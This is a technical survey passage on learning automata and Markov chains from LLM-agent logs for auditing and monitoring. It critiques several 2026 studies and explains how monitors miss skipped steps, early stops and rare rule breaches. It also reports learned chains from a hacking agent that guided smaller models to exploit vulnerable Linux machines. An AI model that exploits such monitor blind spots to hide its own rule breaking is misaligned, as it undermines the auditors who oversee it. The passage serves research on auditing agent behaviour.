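Even a successful version of the program could not have recovered the support agent's error count. To avoid the huge prefix tree, the program started with one state per type of log message, and merging can only remove distinctions from that machine. The reported accuracy does not reflect this problem because Symeonidis and colleagues used the starting machine to decide which altered traces counted as incorrect, so that machine rejected all of them by construction.

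### Why more data can make the machine worse

A larger log contains more faults. Suppose a logging error drops an event from one run in 1,000. A log of 100 runs probably has no damaged runs, but a log of 100,000 has about 100 damaged runs. In RPNI, EDSM and k-tails, a single fault can block a correct merge, however many undamaged runs are consistent with it.

Simple filters can also stop working as the log grows. Cho and colleagues remove any transition that appears exactly once, unless it is the only one leaving its state. If a fault creates a false transition in one of every 10,000 runs, this filter will almost certainly keep it out of a machine learned from 500 runs. In 50,000 runs, the same transition appears about five times and has a 96% chance of passing the filter.

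In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco replace state merging with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They report that this scales better than combinatorial methods and tolerates more noise in both symbols and labels. They tested it on labelled traces from known languages.

Alergia can tolerate a few faults, but its threshold shrinks as the log grows, so with a large enough log it will detect any real difference between two states, however small. The AIC rule also becomes stricter, because a merge loses more log-likelihood when there are more runs but does not necessarily save more transitions. For example, the HDFS machine that Verwer and Hammerschmidt learned with the AIC rule has two states for the end of the parallel stage. The closing sequence begins next in 58% of cases if the last event was of one type, and in 33% if it was of another.

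Logs that mix different kinds of run contain many such differences. Suppose half of the support agent's cases involve one product and half involve another, and the log does not record which. Tool calls fail 10% of the time for the first product and 30% for the second. For both products, the agent finishes with probability 0.2 at each step and follows the same error rule. The chance that the next event is a failure is 20% at the start of a run. It falls to 18.3% after one success, because the case is now more likely to involve the first product, then to 16.8% after two successes and 15.3% after three.

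The chance keeps falling with every further success, so no deterministic machine with finitely many states can match this log exactly. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and looking only at the next event, Alergia needs about 35,000 runs to distinguish the start from the state after one success, about 64,000 to distinguish one success from two, and about 127,000 to distinguish two from three. Each new state is statistically correct, because the history helps predict what follows. But these states reflect evidence about the product, and an auditor could easily mistake them for something the agent remembers.

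Software updates can be more misleading. Suppose the operator raises the error limit from two to three halfway through the log. In the combined log, half of all second errors lead to an immediate handover. The learned machine will show an agent that hands over at random after two errors, although each version followed a strict rule.

### What the remedies discard

The simplest remedy is to lower $\alpha$. Going from 0.05 to one in a million doubles Alergia's threshold, so the learner needs about four times as many runs to detect a given difference. In the two-product example, the first unwanted split becomes detectable at about 137,000 runs instead of 35,000. A lower $\alpha$ also delays useful splits. If the support agent's tools fail 2% of the time, and the learner processes the state after the first error before merging successes, it needs about 24,000 runs to find the error count instead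 of 6,000.

Balle and colleagues' test has a more lasting effect because the operator specifies the smallest difference that matters, $\mu$. Once the test has enough data to rule out a difference of that size, it returns "equal" and the learner merges the states. The learner therefore stops looking for ever smaller differences, but it can also lose a strict rule that rarely applies. With $\mu$ set to 0.01, for example, it could merge states that differ only through the limit of five errors.

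A fixed minimum count, such as the 25 visits that Verwer and Hammerschmidt required of merge candidates on PAutomaC, excludes less and less as the log grows. Balle and colleagues use a minimum share of the runs, which excludes the same behaviour at any log size. For a machine with four states and four symbols, and a permitted error of 0.1, their formula discards states that fewer than about 0.23% of runs reach. In a log of ten million runs, the runs could visit such a state more than 20,000 times. Verwer and Hammerschmidt warn against removing infrequent states just to reduce false alarms, because a system with parallel events really has many of them.

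An operator can handle mixed populations by segmenting the log and learning a separate machine for each software version, task or customer group, if the log records them. This leaves less data for each machine. Dividing 50,000 runs among ten versions and ten types of task gives about 500 per segment. When tools fail 2% of the time, the learner needs about 1,300 runs to find the error count, even if it merges successes first, so it would probably miss that rule in every segment.

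If nobody recorded when the software changed, the learner can look for the change in the log. Balle and colleagues propose a detector that estimates the share of runs visiting each state of the current machine, then repeats the estimate on later runs. If any share changes by more than a set amount, the system learns a new machine from scratch. To detect changes of more than ten percentage points in a four-state machine with 95% confidence, the detector needs about 4,600 runs for its first estimate.

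Detecting smaller changes takes far more runs. When tools fail 2% of the time, fewer than 1% of runs reach a second error, so raising the error limit from two to three changes each of these shares by less than one percentage point. A detector sensitive to changes of half a percentage point would need about 1.8 million runs for its first estimate alone.

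## How is an agent's log turned into a sequence of symbols?

If an abstraction function gives two kinds of log entry the same symbol, no learning algorithm can distinguish them directly, no matter how good its merge test is or how large the log is. Whoever writes the function therefore determines which rules the learned automaton could represent.

### One log, three alphabets

Suppose a customer asks the support agent for a refund on a £40 order. The table lists the run's eight log entries, with their symbols under three abstraction functions. The function in the last column combines each tool call with its result into one symbol.

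| Log entry | Roles only | Tool names | Tool and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a refund | user | user | user |
| Agent looks up the order | assistant | lookup | |
| Order system returns the order | tool | result | lookup-ok |
| Agent requests a £40 refund | assistant | refund | |
| Payment system times out | tool | result | refund-error |
| Agent requests a £400 refund | assistant | refund | |
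| Payment system refuses the amount | tool | result | refund-error |
| Agent hands the case to a human | assistant | handover | handover |

A learner given only the roles can find that calls and results alternate, but little else. With the tool names, it can find that refunds follow lookups, but it can't distinguish a failed refund from a successful one. Adding the result shows the two errors that lead to the handover. None of the three alphabets shows that the agent asked for ten times the price of the order.

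A coarse alphabet can also make a simple rule look like a complicated one. Take the four-state support agent with its original probabilities, and write c for every call, whether it succeeds or fails. After $n$ calls, the probability that the next event is a handover is

$$\frac{n-1}{4n+8},$$

which is about 6% after two calls, 10% after three and 12.5% after four, and approaches 25%. As with the log that mixed two products, no finite deterministic machine can reproduce these values exactly. The agent follows a strict rule, but its log now shows a chance of handover that creeps upwards as the case goes on.

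A finer alphabet can have the opposite effect. If the function keeps the number in an error message such as "attempt 2 of 2", even a directly-follows automaton captures the rule. Whether a state counts as hidden therefore depends on the alphabet as well as the agent. But finer alphabets need more data, because they allow more combinations of events. An alphabet of 42 symbols has 1,764 possible pairs of neighbouring events, and splitting each symbol into three result categories raises that to 15,876.

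### Is there a natural set of states?

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, requires a set of states, a mapping from observations to states, transitions that someone has checked, and a criterion for when the task is over. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *State-Centric Decision Process* that the environments of language agents do not supply these. A web browser or a terminal returns only text, whereas chess comes with all four.

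A state should keep whatever in the history matters for what comes next, and they argue that this depends on the agent's goal. An agent that summarises web pages can ignore differences between histories that an agent making a purchase must track. A mapping from histories to states that suited every goal would have to keep almost the whole history, and any coarser mapping suits only some goals. More data would not help, because transition probabilities have no meaning until someone has chosen the states.

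Jeong and colleagues have the agent define its states as it works. Before acting, it writes a sentence describing how the world should look next, for example that it has computed an athlete's average pace. It then acts and checks the sentence against what it observes. If the sentence holds, it becomes a certified state. After repeated failures, the agent rewrites the rest of its plan. A follow-up, *World State Generator* (2026), describes the same scheme and notes that when a state fails, the check also records what the agent observed instead.

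Such an agent's logs would contain explicit states, which ordinary logs lack. A learner would still have to decide when sentences from different runs mean the same thing, and the check that certifies a sentence can be wrong.

The claim that no abstraction suits every purpose is convincing, and it also applies to audits, where the right abstraction depends on the auditor's question rather than the agent's goal. For example, someone studying error handling needs symbols that record results, while someone studying refunds needs symbols that record amounts. The claim is a weaker objection to state merging than to decision processes, because a merging algorithm needs only a finite alphabet and infers the states from the order of the symbols. A harness with named tools already provides part of that alphabet. The objection is stronger against methods that treat each symbol as a complete state, because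 no later step can restore a distinction that the symbols omit.

### Rules written in advance

Cho and colleagues turn each message into a symbol using fixed rules, applied in order of priority. If the message contains a tool call, the symbol comes from the tool's name. Otherwise it comes from an action tag or, if there is no tag, from a command in a block of code. If the message has none of these, the symbol combines the sender's role with the type of content.

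The rules differ between datasets. For the coding agent SWE-agent, they sort raw commands into groups such as search, navigate, edit, execute and submit. For the web tasks of Mind2Web, they keep the type of action, such as clicking or typing, but drop the page element and the text typed, so a click on "Cancel" and a click on "Buy" become the same symbol. The rules also drop file contents, message texts and message recipients. Cho and colleagues return to the raw messages to predict failures, adding error rates and message lengths for each state, but they don't use these to build the machine.

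Fixed rules can also put too much information into the alphabet. In GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone-navigation runs, the final symbol is either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, which is the run's outcome. Failure can be predicted perfectly from that symbol alone, so Cho and colleagues leave this dataset out of their main failure results.

The rules always give the same entry the same symbol, so repeating the extraction on a log produces the same sequence. Cho and colleagues found the same state count across five random splits of each dataset. That is weak evidence for their choice of alphabet, because the state count of a directly-follows automaton doesn't change as long as every symbol appears in every training set. They acknowledge that the rules require knowledge of each domain, and leave automatic discovery of an alphabet to future work.

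Someone who wants to check a known requirement can avoid most of this loss. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that reads one run, keeps its actions, argument names and argument values, and then translates a written specification into the same vocabulary. This monitor could catch the £400 refund if the specification limits refunds. But its vocabulary comes from the run it is checking, and a learner that compares thousands of runs needs symbols that recur, while amounts and names change between runs.

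### Why replay fitness cannot choose the alphabet

Cho and colleagues tested how much the level of detail matters by comparing their default alphabet with a roles-only alphabet and two other variants on replay fitness and failure prediction. They measured prediction by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

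| Dataset | Alphabet | Symbols | Replay fitness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Roles only | 4 | 1.000 | 0.688 |
| SWE-smith | Default | 9 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| SWE-agent | Roles only | 2 | 1.000 | 0.663 |
| SWE-agent | Default | 18 | 0.999 | 0.659 |

Fitness stayed at or above 0.999 in every case, but this follows almost entirely from the definition of fitness. A directly-follows automaton can replay a trace if every pair of neighbouring symbols in the trace also occurs in the log it was built from. If a is followed by b in that log, and we merge symbols so that a becomes A and b becomes B, then A is followed by B in the new log. Every trace the automaton could replay with the fine alphabet can therefore still be replayed with the coarse one, though Cho and colleagues' filter for transitions seen only once can cause small exceptions. The high fitness is thus little evidence for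 their conclusion that the machine's structure is robust to the level of detail. Fitness is always perfect when a single symbol stands for everything, so choosing an alphabet by fitness would mean choosing the least informative one.

Failure prediction is a better test, because it can get worse when the alphabet leaves out important information. The default alphabet did at least as well as the roles-only alphabet on ten of the twelve datasets. The two differed by at least 0.05 on only four datasets, and the default was better on all four, by 0.05 to 0.20. Three of these are the customer-service suites of tau2-bench, where roles alone don't show which tool the agent called. The fourth is GUI-Odyssey, where the default alphabet contains the outcome.

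The experiment provides little evidence about alphabets finer than the default, because the other two variants are the same as the default on both datasets in the table, and none of the variants adds arguments or results to the symbols. An alphabet that predicts failure well may still be useless to an auditor who wants to know something else, such as who received an email.

### Labels chosen by a language model

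Fixed rules work poorly when an agent's actions are free-form commands and the replies are pages of terminal output. For their hacking agent, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let a language model devise the alphabet in three stages:

1. The model reads the interactions from all runs against one target and proposes categories. An action gets a category and sometimes a target. An observation gets a label for its value and what it concerns, such as EXPLOITABLE_FILE.
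2. The model reads the accumulated list of categories and merges those with similar meanings.
3. The model goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of categories, one for the action and one for the observation.

In one run, the agent lists the commands its account may execute with administrator rights, and the reply shows that it may execute all of them. The abstract trace records only that a check of these rights revealed something exploitable. It omits the exact command and the wording of the reply, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues keep a list of frequent commands for each action category, so a reader can partly reverse the abstraction.

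This method can capture the meaning of a result, which tool names cannot. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the resulting alphabet as stable, but they report no experiment that labels the same runs twice, uses a different labelling model or compares the labels with a person's. If the model uses two synonyms for one kind of event, the visits are split between two symbols, and Alergia has less evidence for every comparison. If the second stage merges two categories that matter, the learner cannot recover the difference from the symbols themselves.

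The labels are harder to interpret because, in the third stage, the model can access the whole run when it labels each step. It may label an observation exploitable because the agent exploited it five steps later. The learned automaton would then show a strong link between that state and success, partly created by the labelling. The model could also label a second error as a repeated one, and the learned automaton would then include a memory of errors even if the agent had none.

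The other difficulty is that the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran the agent and labelled its runs. If it misread terminal output during the attack, it may well make the same mistake when labelling. The symbol would then record the misreading, and the learned automaton would make a mistaken action look well founded.

Sharma and colleagues use a language model for a narrower task, deciding whether two screenshots in their log show the same state of a program. Simple image measures settle the clear cases, and a multimodal model compares the remaining pairs side by side. It is instructed to ignore window decorations, small font differences and changed timestamps, but to treat different data, error messages or available controls as a change of state. These instructions amount to an abstraction function in plain English. They suit only some purposes, since someone checking whether an agent met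 a deadline would need the timestamps.

Unlike labels, pairwise judgements may not sort screens into consistent groups. The model might match screen A with B and B with C, but not A with C. A learner needs groups in which all the screens match each other, so the result can depend on which pair it merges first.

Sharma and colleagues' method is also sensitive to a single missed match. It treats a state as essential if every path to the end passes through it. Suppose three training runs all show a program's main window, but the model fails to match the third screenshot with the other two. The merged graph then has two main windows on alternative paths. Neither lies on every path, so the method classifies both as optional, and a later run that skips the main window passes the check. They tested the whole procedure on 28 synthetic runs but did not measure matching errors separately.

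### Symbols chosen by a statistical criterion

A statistical procedure can define the symbols instead, although someone still has to choose what it measures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) converts each step into a list of numbers, using rules that record the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry, or a neural network that encodes the agent's written reasoning. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps. It tries several cluster counts and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to the rest of their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. Each cluster becomes a state of a Markov chain.

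Of these methods, only this one can use the reasoning text. But the score is higher for groups that are easy to separate, whether or not the agent behaves differently after them. Refunds to two different accounts may have nearly identical numbers but very different consequences. The retry feature also makes the symbol depend on earlier steps.

Tran-Truong and Le state that no single mapping from log to symbols is canonical. They recommend reporting the mapping with any reliability estimate. If a chain fails its statistical tests, they recommend that the operator divide the log or choose new features. They also estimate uncertainty by resampling the runs. Repeating the clustering for each resample gave comparable but wider intervals.

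But their traces were synthetic and easy to cluster. Each kind of step had its own coordinate, set to 1 for that kind and 0 for the others, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The halfway point between two kinds of step was nearly nine standard deviations from either, so clustering errors were very unlikely. Steps from a real agent would overlap far more. Tran-Truong and Le leave real benchmark traces to future work because using them first requires stable definitions of the features.

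TriCEGAR, a system that Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, built for monitoring agents, selects distinctions by how well they predict the next tool call. At each call it records a snapshot of variables that a developer has selected, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. It then grows a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. For a set of snapshots $B$ and a question that splits it into $B_{\text{yes}}$ and $B_{\text{no}}$, the information gain is

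$$H(A\mid B)-\frac{|B_{\text{yes}}|}{|B|}H(A\mid B_{\text{yes}})-\frac{|B_{\text{no}}|}{|B|}H(A\mid B_{\text{no}}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next action $A$, a measure of its unpredictability in bits. The tree always asks the question with the largest gain.

In the support agent example, this criterion misses the difference between no errors and one error. Suppose the developer logs the error count, and the agent can call a tool, finish or hand over. In 100 runs with the expected proportions, asking whether there have been two errors gains 0.34 bits, because the agent always hands over after two errors. Asking whether there has been at least one error gains only 0.09 bits. Once the tree has separated the cases with two errors, asking about one error gains nothing, because the agent chooses its next action the same way after one error as after none.

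The tree therefore stops with two working states, "fewer than two errors" and "two errors". This abstraction discards the difference between zero errors and one, which the log recorded. In the resulting model, every call has about an 8% chance of leading to the second error, so the agent can hand over after its first call. The true agent cannot reach a second error on its first call, and has a 25% chance of reaching it on any call after the first error.

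Koohestani and colleagues plan a refinement step that would look for paths in the model that no recorded run supports, and split the states responsible. This step could detect the impossible handover, but they intend to choose the split by the same information gain, which is zero here. They have not finished this step or the questions about text variables. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered runs of a simple file-handling agent, the system detected unusual run lengths and unusual proportions of reads and writes. It also raised many false alarms about the proportions, and they attribute these to states that are too general. The system rebuilds the tree periodically as the log grows, so a state's meaning may change from one month to the next. They did not test how often this happens.

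*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract features from the text that each part of an agent produces, then trains a decision tree on those features to separate successful from failed runs. The method acts on the features only if the tree reaches an average F1 score of at least 0.6 on held-out runs. F1 for failures combines the share of failures found with the share of predicted failures that are correct, and this is averaged with the same score for successes. Someone learning an automaton could apply a similar threshold to its alphabet. Passing would show that the symbols carry information about success, but not that labelling the log again would produce the same symbols.

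### From a wrong label to a false transition

One wrong symbol changes two pairs of adjacent symbols in a trace, and the learner cannot detect that either pair is false. Suppose a language model labels the support agent's log and mislabels 1% of successful calls as failures. Half of all runs contain a real error, and these runs have three successful calls on average, so about 3% of them gain an extra apparent error. In each of those runs, the agent seems to continue after its second error. An auditor with 1,000 runs would find about 15 apparent breaches of a rule that the agent never broke, and the learned machine would show the agent continuing after about 6% of second errors.

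Like dropped events, these false breaches increase as the log grows. With little data, though, a learner is more likely to mistake a mislabelled step for real behaviour. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs of at most 20 steps for each target. If their labeller were right 98% of the time, a full set of 400 steps would contain about eight wrong symbols, enough to create up to 16 false transitions.

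Fixed rules, by contrast, make consistent mistakes. Suppose a payment tool reports failures in messages marked as successful, and the rule checks only that mark. Every failure of that tool is then labelled a success, and the labelled log shows the agent handing over cases for no visible reason. Because the mistake is consistent, the learner will treat this as a regular part of the agent's behaviour. Labelling the log again with the same rule would reproduce the mistake. Labelling it again with a different model could expose some of the random errors, but to find this one, somebody has to read the raw entries behind the transition.

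## What have these learners produced from LLM-agent traces?

In 2026, two studies built state machines from the raw messages in agents' logs. Cho and colleagues built small automata from twelve public datasets and compared them with the output of several standard learners. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran Alergia on the traces of a security-testing agent. Nobody knows the true machine behind any of these logs, so both groups judged their results by other measures, some of which detect very little.

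### One state for each kind of event

The twelve datasets cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and teams of agents, and each contains 184 to 8,337 traces. Cho and colleagues trained on 80% of the traces in each dataset and tested on the rest. The customer-service traces come from four models released in the first half of 2025, and half of the web traces in WebArena have about five steps or fewer. Many of these runs are therefore simpler than those an operator would record today.

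The method has three steps:

1. Build the prefix tree of the training traces.
2. Merge all tree states that the same event leads to.
3. Delete every transition that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The result is a directly-follows automaton. The support agent's log has four runs: t d, t e d, e t d and e e h. This example omits the third step because most transitions in such a small log occur once. The tree's ten states become five: a start state and one each for t, e, d and h. The state for e combines first and second errors, so the automaton allows t, e, d or h after any error and no longer tracks how many errors have occurred. Unlike Alergia and k-tails, the method merges states without comparing what can follow them.

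Cho and colleagues earlier described a different merge. In a June 2026 article, they wrote that they join states with identical continuations, which gives the smallest deterministic automaton for the recorded traces. In an abstract for a machine-learning workshop, they called their machine "provably minimal". For the four-run log, this merge gives a machine with six states and no loops, which accepts only the recorded runs and their beginnings. A machine without loops needs more states than its longest trace has events. The held-out traces of the coding agent SWE-agent average about 56 events, so this merge could not have produced the 25 states reported in the article. In the full paper, Cho and colleagues now describe the result as the directly-follows automaton, not the minimal one.

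The diagrams are easy to read. For SWE-smith, another set of coding traces, the machine has 10 states and 17 transitions. The agent runs a command, receives the output, edits a file, receives the output, and repeats these steps until it submits its work. The airline customer-service agent has one loop for calling tools and another for talking to the customer. Someone who has never seen these agents would quickly learn how their work is organised, though an operator who knows the list of tools could have guessed most of it.

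Some states reflect the abstraction function more than the agent. Cho and colleagues sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories to build the SWE-agent machine. Even so, 16 of the machine's 25 states occur only in failed runs, and they attribute these 16 to rare variants in how their rules parsed tool output. An auditor who assumed that each state represented a kind of behaviour would misread those 16.

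### How the learners compare

The table gives the number of states for four of the datasets, with replay fitness on the held-out traces in brackets. Replay fitness is the share of a trace's events that the machine can reproduce in order, averaged over all traces.

| | Mind2Web | SWE-agent | WebArena | tau2-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 500 | 2,000 | 8,337 | 1,824 |
| Event symbols | 7 | 24 | 24 | 42 |
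| Cho and colleagues | 8 (1.000) | 25 (0.999) | 25 (1.000) | 43 (1.000) |
| Alergia | 8 (1.000) | 35 (0.999) | 149 (1.000) | 75 (0.999) |
| k-tails, k = 1 | about 35 (0.965) | about 75 (0.996) | about 30 (0.743) | about 210 (0.930) |
| RPNI | 476 (0.970) | 59,510, unfinished (0.646) | 382 (1.000) | 63,897, unfinished (0.491) |
| EDSM | 1 (1.000) | 1 (1.000) | 1 (1.000) | 1 (1.000) |

Cho and colleagues' main result is that their machines have between 15 and 3,036 times fewer states than RPNI's. Textbook RPNI merges everything into one state when it has no rejected strings, but their version hardly merges at all because they hold that merging is unsafe without negative examples. According to the main text, all the automata learners come from the Python library AALpy, but the implementation notes describe RPNI as a separate TypeScript program, so slow Python code does not explain why RPNI ran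 out of time. The notes list a 120-second limit for merging states, while a separate comparison of running times shows the SWE-agent run ending after 36 seconds.

The June article also reports that SWE-agent's prefix tree had 59,510 states before any merging. RPNI's result has the same number of states, so the program had apparently merged nothing when it stopped. The advertised 2,380-fold compression is then measured against the raw tree. Any learner that merged well would get a high ratio by this measure, and the ratio would grow with the size of the log.

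Cho and colleagues' construction always returns one more state than there are event symbols, so the low state counts of their own machines are not a finding either. This is also why the count did not vary across random splits of the data. Another argument in the June article is that three very different methods produce nearly the same number of states. But one of them is a hidden Markov model, and according to the paper's implementation notes, Cho and colleagues set its number of states to match that of their own machines.

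Alergia is the more informative comparison because it received the same traces and its number of states was not fixed in advance. On Mind2Web it agrees with the directly-follows automaton, but on WebArena it returns six times as many states. Cho and colleagues ran it with $\alpha = 0.005$, which makes it merge more readily than the 0.05 used in the examples above, so the extra states do not come from a setting that discourages merging. They say that Alergia overestimates the number of states, but the right number is unknown without a true machine to compare against. Some of the 149 states may record memory that a directly-follows automaton cannot represent, and others may reflect a mixture of tasks, but the state counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

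K-tails merges states too cautiously. Each state has only the transitions recorded for it, so a new trace soon includes one that is missing. On WebArena, k-tails has slightly more states than the directly-follows automaton but reproduces only 74% of the average held-out trace. A directly-follows automaton pools all occurrences of an event in one state, so it has nearly all the transitions it needs after processing a small part of the log.

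### What a perfect replay score is worth

EDSM's single state permits any sequence, so it has a perfect replay fitness score on all four datasets. The score falls when a machine forbids behavior that occurred, but permitting impossible behavior does not lower it.

Merging two states cannot lower fitness, because the merged state keeps the transitions of both and every trace that the tree could replay remains possible. Cho and colleagues prove this for their own merge. On the training traces, only deleting rare transitions can lower fitness. A directly-follows automaton can replay a held-out trace if each of the trace's pairs of neighbouring events appeared in training, and 5% to 15% of the training traces were enough for a fitness of 0.99 on held-out traces.

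Averaging also hides faults. Suppose each trace has 30 events, and a trace that breaks the learned rules does so at one event and otherwise replays normally. A fitness of 0.997, the lowest that Cho and colleagues report for their machines, would then mean that 9% of the traces break the rules. An auditor would want to find those traces, but the score does not identify them.

The score also doesn't detect a run that stops too early. Every state in these machines is accepting, so cutting off the end of a trace has no effect on its fitness. Cho and colleagues confirmed this in a test. If the support agent failed twice and then stopped without handing the case to a human, its trace e e would replay perfectly.

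Process mining, a field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs, has long measured precision alongside fitness. Precision compares what a model permits at each point with what the log contains there. Cho and colleagues ran three process-mining programs on their datasets. On SWE-agent, the two that could replay the traces had a fitness of 1.00 but a precision of 0.20 and 0.13, so most of what their models allowed never occurred in the traces. Cho and colleagues measured the precision of their own machines differently, by counting how many artificial traces the machine rejects, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

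### Shuffled and altered traces

The tests on artificial traces are still the best evidence that the small automata capture some structure in the real ones. Cho and colleagues' automata rejected every random sequence of symbols and at least 99.9% of the traces made by shuffling the events of real ones. Such tests are needed because learners with the same fitness can differ greatly in how many shuffled traces they accept. On WebArena, every learner in the table except k-tails has a fitness of 1.000, but RPNI's automaton accepted 75% of the shuffled traces and the directly-follows automaton accepted only 0.02%. Cho and colleagues compared precision only for those two learners, so their results don't show how Alergia would have done.

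Almost any machine with a few constraints can reject random or shuffled traces. SWE-agent's automaton has about 51 transitions, while 24 symbols could form 576 pairs, so a random sequence soon contains a forbidden pair. Shuffled traces have the right events in the right proportions, but they break the turn-taking of the conversation. In the SWE-agent log, half of all events are messages with the role of user, and the learned machine never accepts two in a row. If a trace has ten user messages and ten actions, only 11 of its 184,756 possible arrangements keep the user messages apart. A machine with only this rule would reject 99.99% of the shuffles.

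The harness enforces that rule whatever the agent is doing, because its loop returns a message to the model after each action. The shuffled traces therefore show that the automaton has learned the loop's alternation between actions and messages, a real but unsurprising pattern.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Cho and colleagues altered held-out traces in several ways and counted how many of the altered traces their automata rejected:

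| Change to the trace | SWE-agent | WebArena | tau2-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an event | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Swap two neighbouring events | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Replace an event | 87% | 100% | 77% |
| Delete an event | 97% | 84% | 61% |
| Shuffle the last 30% | 97% | 68% | 100% |

Insertions and swaps usually break the turn-taking, which helps to explain the high figures in the first two rows. Replacing one action with another leaves the turns intact, so the third row is a better test of whether the machine captures the order of steps in the task. For the telecom agent, the machine accepted 23% of the replacements.

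Deletions matter most to someone looking for skipped steps, such as a missing identity check. The telecom machine missed 39% of deletions, and the test probably understates how hard skipped steps are to detect. Cho and colleagues removed one event at a time, which often leaves a tool call without its result or a result without its call. An agent that skips a check omits both, so the remaining trace still alternates correctly between calls and results.

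Cho and colleagues also had no true machine to check the altered traces against. Some of these traces may be runs that the agent could produce, and rejecting those is an error. The unmerged prefix tree would reject nearly all altered traces because it rejects nearly everything new. The evidence for the directly-follows automaton is that it both accepts almost all real traces it has not seen, most of which have an overall order of events that never occurs in the training data, and rejects most altered ones.

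### A security-testing agent

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues chose Alergia because it can in principle find memory that a directly-follows automaton misses. They ran their agent, HackingBuddyGPT, 20 times on each of twelve Linux machines with known weaknesses, and Alergia learned one labelled Markov chain per machine from those runs. The last state of each run also records whether the agent succeeded.

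Two of the chains, with 57 and 41 states, are too large to take in at a glance, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven states. For the 57-state chain, they kept the shortest paths from the start to success and removed the loops. For the 41-state chain, they kept only the most probable transitions from each state, dropped the states that could no longer reach success, and then merged every group of states that can all reach one another. One of these groups contains 11 states, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that a step important for success ended up inside one of the groups.

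The short versions show how the agent tends to succeed. They omit most of the ways it fails and anything it did rarely, so they don't model its full behavior. The omitted behavior may matter more for an audit.

The larger chains were learned from little data. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give no more than 400 steps, so the 57 states have an average of at most seven visits each. At $\alpha = 0.05$, Alergia needs eight visits per state to detect even the largest possible difference, so it can hardly have separated many states by their futures. Most of the 57 states more likely remained separate because their labels differ, since Alergia never merges states with different labels.

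The probabilities are just as uncertain. If each of the 20 runs reached the key discovery once, the 30% chance of immediate success after it is based on six runs and has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also infer from the same chain that every observed path eventually leads to success, but 20 successes in 20 runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

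The harness stops every run after 20 turns, but the chains do not contain this rule. Both of the large chains have loops, so they can generate runs of any length. To represent the limit exactly, a machine would have to count the turns, which could multiply its number of states by as much as 20. Omitting the limit is reasonable if the purpose is to explain the agent's tactics.

### Guiding a weaker model with a learned chain

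Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then tested whether another model could use the knowledge in the chains. They ran two much smaller language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the same twelve machines. Each model made five attempts per machine with each kind of help, for a total of 60 attempts per kind.

| Help given | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Most common path to success | 1.7% | 11.7% |
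| Short written strategy | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Longer written guide | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| One suggestion at each step | 28.3% | 38.3% |

In the last row, a program follows the run through the learned chain. After each command, the small model classifies what happened, and the program moves to the matching state and suggests the next command. With this help, the 14B model went from one success in 60 attempts to 23, and from one machine to six. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observe that small models lose track of where they are in a multi-step plan, and the chain keeps track for them.

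The chain must therefore contain useful information about these tasks, but it is less clear how much the learned states contributed. Every chain came from a stronger model's runs on the same machine the small model was tested on, so the suggestions partly passed on a known solution. The program also warned against repetition and recognised dead ends, which could help a weak model by themselves. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not try the same program with a simple directly-follows chain, or with a successful transcript instead of a chain. Either comparison would show whether Alergia's merging made a difference.

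### Fit on runs the learner has not seen

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report no test of how well the chains fit new runs by the original agent, and they still plan to study whether people find the chains understandable. Testing on new runs matters because a learned automaton can fit its training trace well and new traces poorly. *Trace2ST* (2026) compares ways of reconstructing an industrial controller's program from a recording of its inputs and outputs. An automata learner agreed with the controller 97% of the time on its training trace, but only 40% of the time on held-out traces. In another comparison, adding a second training trace raised its agreement on unseen traces from 34% to just 44%.

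Timers caused much of the trouble. An automaton has no clock, so if the recording has ten readings per second, a three-second delay becomes a row of 30 states. The automaton for one program needed 5,512 states and could not represent any delay absent from the recording. Agents' logs usually list events without regular readings, so these figures do not apply to them directly. But agents have time and turn limits, and a learner that sees only a few runs can memorise those limits just as easily.

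In *Taxi*, published in November 2026, Dar (2026) reports a test on held-out runs of language-model agents. The paper describes a system for analysing large collections of traces and tries it on four agents that use different models but the same harness. The agents examined 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws and had to decide which were real, producing 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps. The system uses text patterns to sort the steps into 29 behaviours, such as reading the flagged code or recovering from an error, and each behaviour becomes a state. Like Cho and colleagues' method, this one records only which event follows which, and it uses no merge test.

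In the diagrams, Gemini 3 Pro alternates between locating code and reading code away from the flagged line. Gemini 2.5 Pro often reaches a verdict directly after reading the flagged code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 tend to consult a tool for known vulnerability patterns first.

On held-out runs, knowing the current behaviour lowers the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3. Also knowing the behaviour before that lowers it by at most another 0.02 bits. Dar concludes that a diagram of simple transitions loses little at this level of detail. That is fair as an average, but a strict rule that depends on earlier behaviour would barely change the figure if it seldom applied. The diagram describes the agents' habits but leaves their next step hard to predict. An uncertainty of 4.2 bits is equivalent to a choice among about 18 equally likely options, and 3.3 bits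 to a choice among about ten.

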